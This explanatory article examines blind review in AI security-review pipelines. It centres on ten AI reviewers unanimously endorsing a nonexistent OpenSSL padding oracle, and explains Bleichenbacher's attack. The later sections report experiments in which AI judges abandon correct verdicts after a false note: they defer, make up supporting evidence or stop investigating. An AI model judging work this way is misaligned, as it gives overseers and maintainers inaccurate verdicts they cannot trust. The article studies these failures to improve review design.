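# Delphi-style blind review and unanimous error in AI review pipelines

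## The false OpenSSL finding and how AI review pipelines work

In Delphi-style blind review, several reviewers assess the same item separately, without seeing each other's verdicts. It is named after the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion anonymously in rounds, with a controlled summary of the group's answers between rounds. Blind review borrows the first step, separate judgement, and doesn't require further rounds. It is now relevant to AI because AI systems search software for security flaws, other AI systems check the results, and the checkers sometimes agree unanimously on something false. In a case that became public in April 2026, all ten AI reviewers endorsed a reported flaw in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. A short test then showed that the flaw did not exist. The case does not show on its own that the reviewers copied one another, or that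 hiding their verdicts would have prevented the mistake.

### What a review pipeline does

A review pipeline is a sequence of AI sessions in which some propose findings and others judge them before anyone acts on them. A session is one run of a language model. The model receives text, such as instructions, source code, a technical specification or notes from earlier work, and produces an answer, sometimes after using tools such as a compiler. A session receives another session's output only if the person or program in charge passes it on. This makes an AI reviewer much easier to isolate than a human expert, who may have talked to colleagues.

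The pipeline starts with AI sessions that are given a body of code and told to look for faults. They produce candidates, which are findings that nobody has confirmed yet. In security work, a candidate usually identifies a piece of code, describes an input that would make it misbehave, and estimates the damage. Reviewers then read the candidate, normally alongside the code, and each returns a verdict of endorse or reject.

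Pipelines differ in what else the reviewers see. In *Adversarial Review*, a protocol for checking code, a main agent works with a reviewer and a critic, and the critic reads and audits the reviewer's assessment. A cold-start reviewer, by contrast, begins in a fresh session and sees no earlier verdicts or discussion of the candidate. A cold start is one way to achieve blind review, which is any review that keeps each judge, whether a person or a model, from seeing the other judges' verdicts.

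At the end of the pipeline someone, usually a human, decides whether to send the candidate to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. A false endorsement wastes their time, because they have to follow the report's argument, try to reproduce the fault and judge how serious it is. They have to do this promptly and in private in case the report is right. This adds to the work they already do on real flaws. OpenSSL (2026), the security advisory of 9 June, gives some idea of that work. Four different finders reported one of its flaws between 12 March and 28 May, and several of the fixes had to go into seven release lines.

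Refusing all AI findings would be a mistake, because many of them are good. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) contrasts the end of curl's bug bounty with OpenSSL's January 2026 release. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying people for reporting flaws; its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had been writing about the burden of AI bug reports since 2024. An AI system from one company, AISLE, found all twelve of the flaws fixed in the OpenSSL release. One was of high severity, a level that OpenSSL flaws have historically reached less than once a year. AISLE quotes a message thanking it for "the high quality of the reports". A review pipeline is supposed to separate findings like these from bad reports before anything reaches the maintainers.

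### Padding oracles

The false candidate was a padding oracle, and the reviewers were mistaken about one step of its mechanism.

RSA, a widely used method of public-key encryption, works on numbers of a fixed size, so software pads a short message to full length in a prescribed format before encrypting it. The receiving software decrypts the message, checks the format and removes the padding. If an outsider can tell whether that check passed, perhaps from an error message or a difference in timing, the software is a padding oracle.

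In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that enough of these answers reveal the message. An attacker who has intercepted an RSA ciphertext cannot read the number *m* inside it, but can alter the ciphertext so that it decrypts to *m·s* modulo *n*, where *n* is part of the public key and the attacker picks *s*. In the padding format that Bleichenbacher attacked, PKCS#1 v1.5, a correctly padded message begins with fixed bytes, so as a number it must lie between 2*B* and 3*B*, where *B* = 2^(8(*k*−2)) for a key *k* bytes long. A "yes" from the oracle then means that for some whole number *r*

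2*B* ≤ *m·s* − *r·n* < 3*B*, and so (2*B* + *r·n*)/*s* ≤ *m* < (3*B* + *r·n*)/*s*.

Each "yes" narrows the ranges in which *m* can lie, and the attacker keeps choosing new values of *s* until only one possibility is left. Bleichenbacher's version took about a million queries, and later refinements brought this down to as few as 3,800 for a 1024-bit key. The queries, or probes, are altered ciphertexts that the original sender never sent.

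Padding oracles keep reappearing. Cloudflare (2016) described one in OpenSSL, of a different cryptographic type, in the code that fixed an earlier attack. Two decades after Bleichenbacher's paper, researchers used an RSA oracle to sign a message with the private key of facebook.com's web certificate. Anyone who knows this history has good reason to take a report of a padding oracle in OpenSSL seriously before reading the code, and the same presumably goes for a language model trained on the security literature.

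### The claim and the test

Abhinav Agarwal, a senior software developer at the data-security company Rubrik, spent 31 days in early 2026 directing AI agents (model sessions with a task and tools) at seven targets, including security libraries, major compilers and the text of the C++ standard. This work led to Refute-or-Promote, a review pipeline that never ran without a person directing it. *RingWraith*, Agarwal's write-up of two genuine flaws in the file-system library libfuse, describes guiding the model through the code's error-handling paths and combining its analysis with manual review. Agarwal did all this alongside a full-time job, for about $250 out of pocket. Such a low cost for a month of work suggests that one person could easily swamp a volunteer project with candidate findings if the filtering failed.

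The OpenSSL candidate concerned the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a format for signed and encrypted messages that secure email uses. The sender encrypts the content with a fresh content-encryption key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's RSA public key and attaches the result. The recipient's software decrypts the attached key, checks the padding, and uses the key to decrypt the content. In GCM, the encryption mode at issue, the content also carries an authentication tag, and the tag check fails if the key is wrong.

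The agents argued, roughly, that an attacker could take a captured message and swap the encrypted key for a probe. If the probe had valid padding, OpenSSL would recover the real content key, the tag check would pass and decryption would succeed. If the padding was invalid, decryption would fail. Anyone who could tell success from failure would therefore learn whether the padding was valid, which is all that Bleichenbacher's attack requires. The candidate scored 5.9 out of 10 for severity on CVSS, a standard scale.

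The error is in the claim that valid padding yields the real key, which is true only for the original ciphertext. A probe is a different ciphertext, so even when its padding happens to be valid, it decrypts to some other string of bytes. OpenSSL tries to decrypt the content with those bytes, and the tag check fails. Invalid padding also leads to a failure. The attacker sees the same result in both cases and so learns nothing from the probe.

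The mistake is easy to make because in ordinary use every ciphertext is genuine, so good padding and the right key occur together. One occurs without the other only when someone is sending probes, which is the situation the candidate was about.

Ten dedicated reviewers, including a senior-tier arbiter (a session of a more capable model), agreed that the flaw was real. A separate session with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. OpenSSL returned identical values for the two cases that ended in a wrong key. An oracle requires a visible difference between such cases, so the test disproved the finding.

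Nothing had prevented an earlier test, since OpenSSL is free to download and compile. Agarwal attributes the omission partly to habit, because the agents' instructions carried over a way of working from the C++ standard, where the work consists of reasoning about prose that can't be executed.

Agarwal says in some places that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw and in others that ten did. The two counts are consistent if the larger one covers the whole first campaign against OpenSSL, including sessions that hunted for candidates or worked on something else, and the smaller one covers only the sessions assigned to judge this candidate. On that reading, the unanimous verdict came from ten agents. Many of the others may never have been asked about the flaw, so they shouldn't be counted as 70 further endorsements. The larger figure is also a loose one, since Agarwal uses the same "80+" for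 the agents in a fruitless campaign against the Chrome browser.

### A real oracle nearby

"A flaw that did not exist" accurately describes the claim that the ten reviewers endorsed, but the function did have a real flaw. On 16 April 2026, Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported a Bleichenbacher oracle in CMS_decrypt(), the OpenSSL function that decrypts CMS messages. OpenSSL published it in June as CVE-2026-42768.

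Gaynor's flaw requires conditions that Agarwal's account of the false one does not mention. A CMS message can carry several encrypted keys, one for each recipient. If the program calling OpenSSL did not supply the recipient's certificate, the library tried every entry, even after one had succeeded. An attacker could write a message with two entries, one wrapping a real content key under the victim's public key and the other holding a probe. This makes a real key available while OpenSSL processes the probe, which the ten reviewers had wrongly taken for granted. The outcome can then depend on the probe's padding. In another variant, the program does supply a certificate but the message contains no matching recipient, so OpenSSL substitutes a random key. The attacker must then be able to compare both the error code and the decrypted output.

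OpenSSL rated the flaw as low severity because it knew of no application that would give a remote attacker such an opening and thought one very unlikely to exist. The repair was still a substantial change to how these functions handle bad RSA padding, and the project did not apply the proper fix to older release lines because it would have broken existing behaviour. If maintainers had believed the false report, they might have faced a similar choice for no reason.

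The reviewers were still wrong, because the specific mechanism they endorsed fails, and a report describing it would have sent maintainers to the wrong place. But the three test cases, as Agarwal describes them, refuted only one route to an oracle and did not cover messages with two recipients. Anyone who took them as proof that CMS_decrypt() had no padding oracles would also have been wrong.

After the failure, Agarwal made a practical test compulsory for every candidate and began a second OpenSSL campaign on 29 March. Agarwal credits this campaign with finding a way to exhaust the memory of software that uses the QUIC network protocol. The flaw is real, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists Agarwal as its finder, but the June advisory dates the report to 18 March, eleven days before the second campaign began. Perhaps the two campaigns overlapped, or one of the dates is wrong. Either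 way, the order of events is weak evidence that the new rule led to the discovery. Agarwal also concedes that the choice of targets, the prompts and the operator's skill changed along the way, and no one has independently repeated the work.

### What the ten verdicts leave open

A natural explanation for the failure is that the sessions influenced one another. An early session would endorse the flaw, the next would read the endorsement and agree, and by the tenth the matter would look settled. Psychologists would call this anchoring, where a verdict seen earlier sways a later judgement, or conformity, where people shift their judgement towards what others in the group have said. If that is what happened, blind review is the obvious remedy.

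Agarwal does not say whether the ten reviewers saw one another's verdicts. The finished pipeline has rules about who sees what, but Agarwal describes the first OpenSSL campaign as coming before the pipeline, so those rules don't show what the ten reviewers saw. Agarwal has released the 56 rules and a playbook for running the process. The logs of prompts, outputs and decisions for each candidate would be more useful here, but Agarwal is withholding them because they contain details of undisclosed flaws, and plans to release a scrubbed subset later.

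Agarwal attributes the error to an assumption the agents shared, and behind it to habits of thought that come from shared training data, rather than to the agents influencing one another. Ten sessions could each arrive at "valid padding, therefore the real key" without reading the other nine. This explanation is plausible, and the argument the agents endorsed certainly contains the assumption. But it is still an inference, because the ten verdicts would look the same whether each reviewer made the mistake independently or the others adopted it from the first.

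The OpenSSL case alone cannot show that anchoring caused the error or that a cold start is the cure, because the session that overturned the verdict had a fresh context and also ran the code, which the ten reviewers had not done. Separating the two effects would require a fresh session that could only reason about the text, and a session steeped in the earlier discussion that had to run the test. The first might well have endorsed the flaw, as the ten reviewers did. The second would have obtained the same identical values, since OpenSSL's output does not depend on what the session has read. The test is therefore the likelier cause of the correction, though a fresh context may have helped indirectly by making the session more inclined to test the claim. In another of Agarwal's campaigns, on the library wolfSSL, a cold-start reviewer did correct a unanimous misreading.

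Much of the difficulty comes from confusing hidden verdicts with independent errors. Whoever runs the pipeline can guarantee that judges don't see each other's verdicts. Errors are independent when one judge's mistake on an item doesn't make another judge's mistake on it more likely. That depends on the judges and the items, so no procedure can guarantee it. Even judges who never communicate can make correlated errors, which fall on the same items more often than they would by chance.

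How often blind reviewers are unanimously wrong depends not only on how accurate each one is but also on whether their errors are independent. Suppose ten reviewers each wrongly endorse 30% of false candidates without seeing one another's verdicts. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten endorse a given false candidate is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all reason from the same faulty assumption and so endorse the same 30%, that probability is 30%.

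Whether blind review can prevent unanimous error therefore depends on two things that have to be studied separately. One is whether seeing an endorsement makes a reviewer more likely to endorse, which hiding the verdicts directly addresses. The other is whether reviewers would make the same errors anyway. If so, a tenth endorsement adds little to the first, even when the reviewers are kept apart.

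## How an earlier verdict pulls the next judge towards it

A reviewer that sees one earlier verdict may follow it even when that verdict is wrong. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1970s, mostly using numbers unrelated to the question. In 2026, two teams tested it on AI judges. Most of the models moved towards a false score or verdict, some a long way and a few hardly at all.

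### A number from a wheel

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which a wheel of fortune gave participants a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10, and 45% in the group whose number was 65. A 55-point gap between the wheel's numbers therefore produced a 20-point gap between the estimates. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

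An anchor can also come from the judge's own work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. A reviewer could similarly anchor on its own first impression of a candidate, and hiding other reviewers' verdicts would not prevent that.

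### Two explanations and what they predict

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor and move in the right direction but stop too soon. Later researchers added that people stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 45% when adjusting down from an anchor of 65%, and at 25% when adjusting up from an anchor of 10%.

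Adjustment can explain anchoring only if the anchor lies outside the plausible range. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed to an experiment in which people valued a house with an actual listing price of $74,900. The experimenters showed each person a listing price between $65,900 and $83,900, and the estimates followed the price shown. All these prices were plausible, so nobody had a reason to adjust away from them.

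Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65%, people test whether it could be 65% and recall facts that fit, such as the size of the continent. Those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate, so it comes out high. In one test, 32 students compared a dimension of a landmark with a high or low figure, for example whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres. When they then estimated the same dimension, answers given after the high and low figures differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When they estimated a different dimension, such as the Gate's width, the gap was only 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have influenced both estimates equally.

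That is thin evidence, with only eight students in each condition, but later work measured more directly what people had in mind. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants compared the average price of a German car with a given figure. They were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" after comparing it with 40,000 marks, and words associated with cheap cars after comparing it with 20,000 marks. Two of the three researchers devised the theory, so they are hardly neutral, but they accept that people do adjust when they start from a value they know to be wrong. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start at 0°C and work down.

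The theories also suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, a prize for accuracy or a warning about the bias should make them adjust further. If only one side of the evidence has come to mind, extra effort may just bring up more of that side. The results fit selective accessibility better. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the distortion and its direction helped. People who had more information about the target showed more anchoring than people who had little.

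On this account, looking for reasons why the anchor is wrong should help, and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) report in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* that considering the opposite compensates for the effect. Waiting is less promising, because anchoring was still detectable after a week. Unlike a person who has seen the verdict, a pipeline can start again without it by switching to a cold-start reviewer.

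### Experienced judges and random sentences

A random number can influence professionals even on questions they know well. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested this on lawyers, and *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) gives the details. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a file about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which the experimenters openly described as a random number. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give the same two values. Both groups gave longer sentences after the higher demand, although 79% of the junior lawyers said it was irrelevant to their decision.

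In an earlier study of a rape case, trial judges averaging more than 15 years of experience considered a demand for either 34 or 12 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The higher demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer. Relative to the distance between the anchors, this effect was about as large as in the wheel experiment. Experience did not reduce the bias, but Englich notes that the experienced judges felt much more certain of their equally biased decisions than the junior lawyers did.

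The effect also appears in larger samples. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, found that misleading reference numbers affected decisions across a series of studies with over 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges also imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years.

These were hypothetical cases. Analyses of real court files show that judges give heavy weight to what the prosecution asks for, but a real request reflects someone's view of the case, so following it may be sensible. The same is true of an earlier reviewer's verdict. Anchoring trials in academic peer review are closer to that situation than experiments with dice are.

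### Random scores in front of AI judges

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran an experiment similar to the wheel experiment on eight language models. They used 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. A ninth model wrote the texts and was told to make them competent but not exceptional. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

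Each text came with one of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking scheme. The revision prompt added that the text was a revision. The anchored prompt also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the experimenters had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99 without telling the judge. Running every combination 100 times at each of four settings for output randomness took 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The texts never changed, so a judge unaffected by the extra lines would have given the same average score under all three prompts.

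| Judge | Change in mean score, anchored against plain prompt | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The two increases in acceptance at the bottom of the table could be noise. Size does not explain which models were affected, since the smallest Llama model moved and the middle one did not. These are also older models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

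It is not clear that the prior score itself caused the effect. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with the anchored one, and changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. This looks more like a reaction to any sign that the text had failed before than a pull towards a particular number. On a summary, however, the same model's scores did rise with the prior score, by about 0.27 for each point. The anchored prompt also included the attempt count, which may have affected the scores. The distinction hardly matters to someone designing a pipeline, who can remove the whole block of notes.

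Code review was the least affected category, with an average drop of 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three. That is mildly encouraging for security work, but it rests on five texts, and the judges were grading written answers to code-review tasks, which is a different task from deciding whether a flaw exists. Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment shows that an earlier rejection lowers scores, but not whether an earlier endorsement, as in the OpenSSL case, would raise them.

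Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested yes-or-no questions of fact, or close to it. They used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance, each with a human label in one of three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those 222 when it relabelled them without the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it was shown that label, which is 48% fewer. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the experimenters made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without being shown a label, and it switched to the made-up label on 17 of them, or about 10%.

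Telling the judge to be careful had mixed results. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary instructions, by 0.63 when told to reason through the criteria step by step, and by 0.46 when warned to disregard prior scores. Neither instruction reduced the total effect, but this test covered only one model and one text. The warning worked better on the 219 compliance messages, where GPT-4.1, given the warning, was 74.4% accurate whether or not it saw a wrong label.

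On the 222 mislabelled messages, step-by-step reasoning raised the share that GPT-4.1 corrected without seeing the label from 21.6% to 36.9%. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the model was shown the wrong label, and it corrected only 22.5% even with step-by-step reasoning.

### A false note to a judge that can check

All of these judges could only read. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that could also run the code or query the database. This gave them better evidence to set against somebody else's opinion, but it mostly didn't help them hold their ground.

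Each judge received the full record of another AI agent's attempt at a task, along with tools for inspecting the result. The tasks covered databases, file management, web research, command-line work and bug fixes in real software, and automatic verifiers determined whether each attempt had succeeded. The judge first assessed each attempt three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the attempt three more times with a sentence added to its instructions, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The main measure was the harmful flip rate, the share of the judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong when the sentence was added.

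Brown and colleagues report that an earlier verdict can turn up to 40% of correct verdicts wrong. Pooling their counts over the five sets of tasks gives rates of 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Qwen3-235B, 28% for GPT-OSS-120B and 38% for Claude Opus 4.7. Rates for individual combinations of judge and task range from 3% to 77%, though the 77% comes from only 47 items. Sonnet's pooled rate somewhat understates the effect, because Sonnet had produced the work in two of the five sets and may have been biased towards it. Its rate on the other three was 21%.

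Some flips would have happened anyway, since these models do not always give the same answer twice. When the added sentence came from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete, the judges flipped 8% of their correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert. The 8% is a rough upper limit on the flips due to chance.

Without a note, Opus was the most accurate of the four, at 76%. If the false note appeared only where Opus was right, Opus's accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four. The strongest model may therefore be a bad choice for final arbiter if it is shown the earlier verdicts.

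### How the verdicts went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three failure modes by comparing each judge's run with the note to its run without it.

In over-trust, the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in a database and that the other requirements were met. It still gave the work a failing verdict, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

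Hallucination occurs when the judge makes up support for the note. One judge confirmed that nine files were in the correct folders, then decided that the agent had been working in a backup directory and that the real one was elsewhere, although there was no other directory to check.

In under-investigation, the judge stops looking as soon as it finds something that agrees with the note. In one case, an agent had built a toy table of 12 employees instead of analysing the real table of about 300,000. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real table and rated the work 25% complete. With a note praising the work, it looked only at the toy table and rated it 95% complete.

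A panel of three models sorted the harmful flips by type of failure. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's, while failures by the two open-weight models were more evenly spread across the types. Human annotators who checked 97 flips found 9 cases of hallucination, compared with the panel's 26, but agreed that over-trust was the most common failure.

Over-trust differs from the problem Strack and Mussweiler described. Their participants ended up with one-sided evidence, whereas these judges often had the right evidence and had already drawn the right conclusion from it. Under-investigation is closer to the human pattern. The two Claude models also flipped more often on runs where they had investigated for longer, which parallels one human finding. The correlation is weak, at a little over 0.2, and nobody assigned the amount of effort, so hard cases could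 easily have caused both the longer investigations and the flips.

### Wording, authority and direction

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note affect Sonnet's judgement. They gave it failed attempts and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which kinds were present. For the kinds Sonnet left unmarked, they measured how many it went on to mark when a note mentioned them. Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of these when the note was worded as an assertion that the errors were present, depending on the grammar, and 22% to 24% when it was worded as a request to check for them. The confidence expressed in the note also mattered. Sonnet marked 62% when the wording included "definitely" and 22% when it included "possibly".

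Sonnet followed a domain expert most, at 80%, followed by an unnamed source at 62%, an automated checker at 54% and an earlier AI judge at 38%. A verdict passed along an AI review pipeline would normally come from an earlier AI judge, so the main experiment, which used a human expert, probably overstates the pull in that setting. However, there was no answer key for the kinds of error, and some of the extra marks may have been correct.

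A candidate is itself a claim, usually a confident one, that something is wrong, and the reviewer has to see it. Asking the reviewer whether the flaw exists, instead of stating that it does, seems like an easy precaution.

Notes that condemned the work flipped correct verdicts more often than notes that praised it on four of the five sets of tasks. On the database tasks, condemnation flipped 61% of correct verdicts and praise flipped 34%. The exception was the bug fixes, where praise flipped 36% and condemnation 21%. It is hard to say whether condemnation or praise better resembles a security review, because a reviewer who endorses a false flaw both condemns the code and approves the report.

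The team also tried four remedies on Sonnet, in a test where the note alone flipped 18% of correct verdicts. The most effective was a single line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, which cut the rate to 5%. A set of working rules drawn from the judge's past mistakes cut it to 8%. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each requirement cut it only to 16%, as did a second pass that threw out unsupported rejections. The researchers knew the threat was an appeal to authority when they wrote the two more successful remedies, so those remedies may work less well against subtler influences.

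### Should reviewers see the earlier verdict at all?

Brown and colleagues argue against simply hiding earlier verdicts, because the notes also led judges to abandon wrong conclusions. In the test of remedies, Sonnet corrected 30% of its errors when the note contradicted it, and the one-line warning cut that to 12%. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from better investigation. In one case, the judge needed a film list that was behind a blocked web page. Without a note, it assumed the agent's claim about the list was true. With a note saying the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

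Their counts allow a rough test of the argument. Suppose an earlier verdict contradicts what the judge would have concluded alone. Let *p* be the probability that the judge would have been right, *h* the share of right conclusions it gives up, and *g* the share of wrong ones it gives up. Seeing the earlier verdict improves the judge's accuracy if

*g*(1 − *p*) > *h·p*, or equivalently *p* < *g*/(*g* + *h*).

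For Opus, *h* is 38% and *g* is 65%, so the break-even point is 63%. For Sonnet, they are 11% and 33%, so the break-even point is 75%. In the experiment the note always contradicted the judge, so *p* was the judge's own accuracy, about 75% for both. Seeing the note lowered Opus's overall accuracy by 14 points and barely changed Sonnet's. A real earlier reviewer would be right more often than those notes were. If it were as accurate as the judge and made independent errors, *p* would be 50% when they disagreed, and on these figures both judges would gain from seeing its verdict.

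So the objection to hiding verdicts has some force if the aim is to make one judge as accurate as possible. But a panel exists to provide separate checks, and seeing earlier verdicts weakens those checks. Suppose each reviewer wrongly endorses 30% of false candidates when working alone, and their errors are independent. Two reviewers who cannot see each other's verdicts will both endorse a false candidate 9% of the time. If the second sees the first's endorsement and gives up correct rejections at the rates *h* above, it will endorse 0.3 + 0.7*h* of the candidates that the first wrongly endorsed. That is 37% at Sonnet's rate and 57% at Opus's, which raises the chance that both are wrong to 11% or 17%. This is a good reason to hide the verdicts, at least until each reviewer has given its own.

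Hiding earlier verdicts still leaves the many mistakes that reviewers make on their own. In Brown's control runs, the judges had tools and saw no note, but they still got 24% to 30% of the items wrong. GPT-4.1 did worse on the 222 messages that the older classifier had mislabelled, which were difficult by selection. Without seeing the classifier's answers, it got 174 of them wrong, and 146 of those wrong answers matched the classifier's. With three labels to choose from, a wrong answer picked at random would match only half the time.

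The pull of a single verdict is also too weak to explain ten endorsements out of ten. If nine reviewers each saw one false endorsement and reacted as strongly as Opus, all ten would endorse about one in 500 false candidates (0.3 × 0.57^9). That is some 300 times the rate for ten independent reviewers, but still rare. Unanimous error can be common only if the pull grows as endorsements accumulate or the reviewers share the mistake before they see any verdict. Experimenters have begun to test the first possibility by showing panels of models false peer votes.

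## How agreement spreads when judges see one another

Judges who see one another's verdicts can come to agree through conformity or an information cascade. In conformity, a judge goes along with the group to fit in. In an information cascade, each judge reasonably treats the earlier verdicts as evidence, and after a few verdicts that evidence outweighs the judge's own findings. Either process can turn one or two early mistakes into a unanimous one, though the pull of a single verdict is too weak to do this by itself. Hiding the verdicts prevents both, but milder remedies may not. Anonymity, for example, should weaken the wish to fit in, but a cascade doesn't depend on that wish.

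### Asch's line experiments

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of students one card with a single line and another with three, and asked them to say aloud in turn which of the three matched the single line in length. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others, usually six to eight of them, were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke.

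People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the majority of the group gave a wrong answer, participants gave the same answer about 37% of the time. About a quarter of participants never went along with a wrong majority, and a few almost always did.

The majority's influence grew with its size. Participants who faced a single opponent were nearly as accurate as they were alone. Two opponents raised the error rate to about 14% and three to about 32%, but larger majorities added little. Unanimity mattered more than size. When one of Asch's assistants gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to about 9%, when an assistant dissented by choosing a line even further off than the majority's choice. If AI reviewers behaved like these students, one that read nine endorsements and a rejection would be freer to reject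 than one that read only three endorsements.

### Fitting in and learning from others

Some of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had concluded the majority was probably right and their own eyes were wrong. Others said they had known the majority was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Psychologists still use the names that Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) gave these two motives. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about the world, and normative influence is the wish to meet other people's expectations.

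To separate social pressure from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard put participants in booths, where they pressed buttons to answer and saw lights showing what the others had supposedly answered. Nobody could tell who had given which answer, so a dissenter had little to fear. Participants made fewer errors than they did face to face, but still far more than people judging alone, which suggests that a good part of the effect was informational. Offering a prize to the most accurate groups roughly doubled the errors, presumably because a dissenter might now lose the prize for everyone else. Errors fell steeply when participants wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, even on paper that no one would collect. This is close to blind review, except that participants then saw the other answers and could still change their own.

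*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that had used Asch's task. Conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries with a more collectivist culture. Asch's 37% therefore doesn't hold for people in general, and there is even less reason to expect it from a language model. Conformity was also higher when the lines were harder to tell apart, as informational influence would predict, because other people's answers are more useful when one's own perception is less reliable. Suspected software flaws are much harder to judge than line lengths, so this effect may be stronger in software review.

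### How sensible judges reach a wrong consensus

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes judges who reason perfectly and care only about being right, with no wish to fit in. They still often agree on the wrong answer. In one example, a paper is submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that two other journals have rejected it has good reason to lean towards rejection, so a good paper could become unpublishable.

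When the model is applied to a review pipeline, a candidate is equally likely to be real or false at the outset. Each reviewer gets private evidence about it that points to the correct verdict with probability *p*, independently of the other reviewers' evidence. The reviewers decide in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Each chooses the verdict that is more likely to be right, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

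Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and the candidate is false. The first reviewer has only its own evidence, and so wrongly endorses with probability 0.3. The second can infer the first one's evidence from its verdict. If its own evidence agrees, it gives the same verdict. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. The chances for the first two verdicts are therefore

both endorse: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195

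both reject: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595

one of each: 1 − 0.195 − 0.595 = 0.21.

A third reviewer might see two endorsements but have evidence of its own against the flaw. Two endorsements are 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05, times as likely for a real flaw as for a false one. The reviewer's own evidence favors a false flaw by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The odds are still about 1.3 to 1 that the flaw is real, a probability of 57%, so the reviewer endorses it. It would have endorsed the flaw whatever its own evidence was, so a fourth reviewer who can work this out learns nothing from the third endorsement. If the fourth reviewer's own evidence is also against the flaw, it reaches the same 57% and endorses too. The same is true of every later reviewer, so ten endorsements in a row contain no more evidence than the first two.

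If the first two reviewers disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third is in the same position as the first. This can repeat, but the chance that ten reviewers pass without a cascade is only 0.21^5, or about four in ten thousand. The chance that a cascade, once it comes, is wrong is therefore

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 24.7%, or in general (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

Some of these wrong cascades follow an early disagreement, so not all are unanimous. But whenever the first two reviewers endorse a false candidate, all the later ones do too, so ten reviewers in sequence unanimously endorse 19.5% of false candidates. For ten blind reviewers with independent errors, the figure was about six in a million. If the reviewers saw one another's verdicts, a cascade could easily have produced a result like the OpenSSL one.

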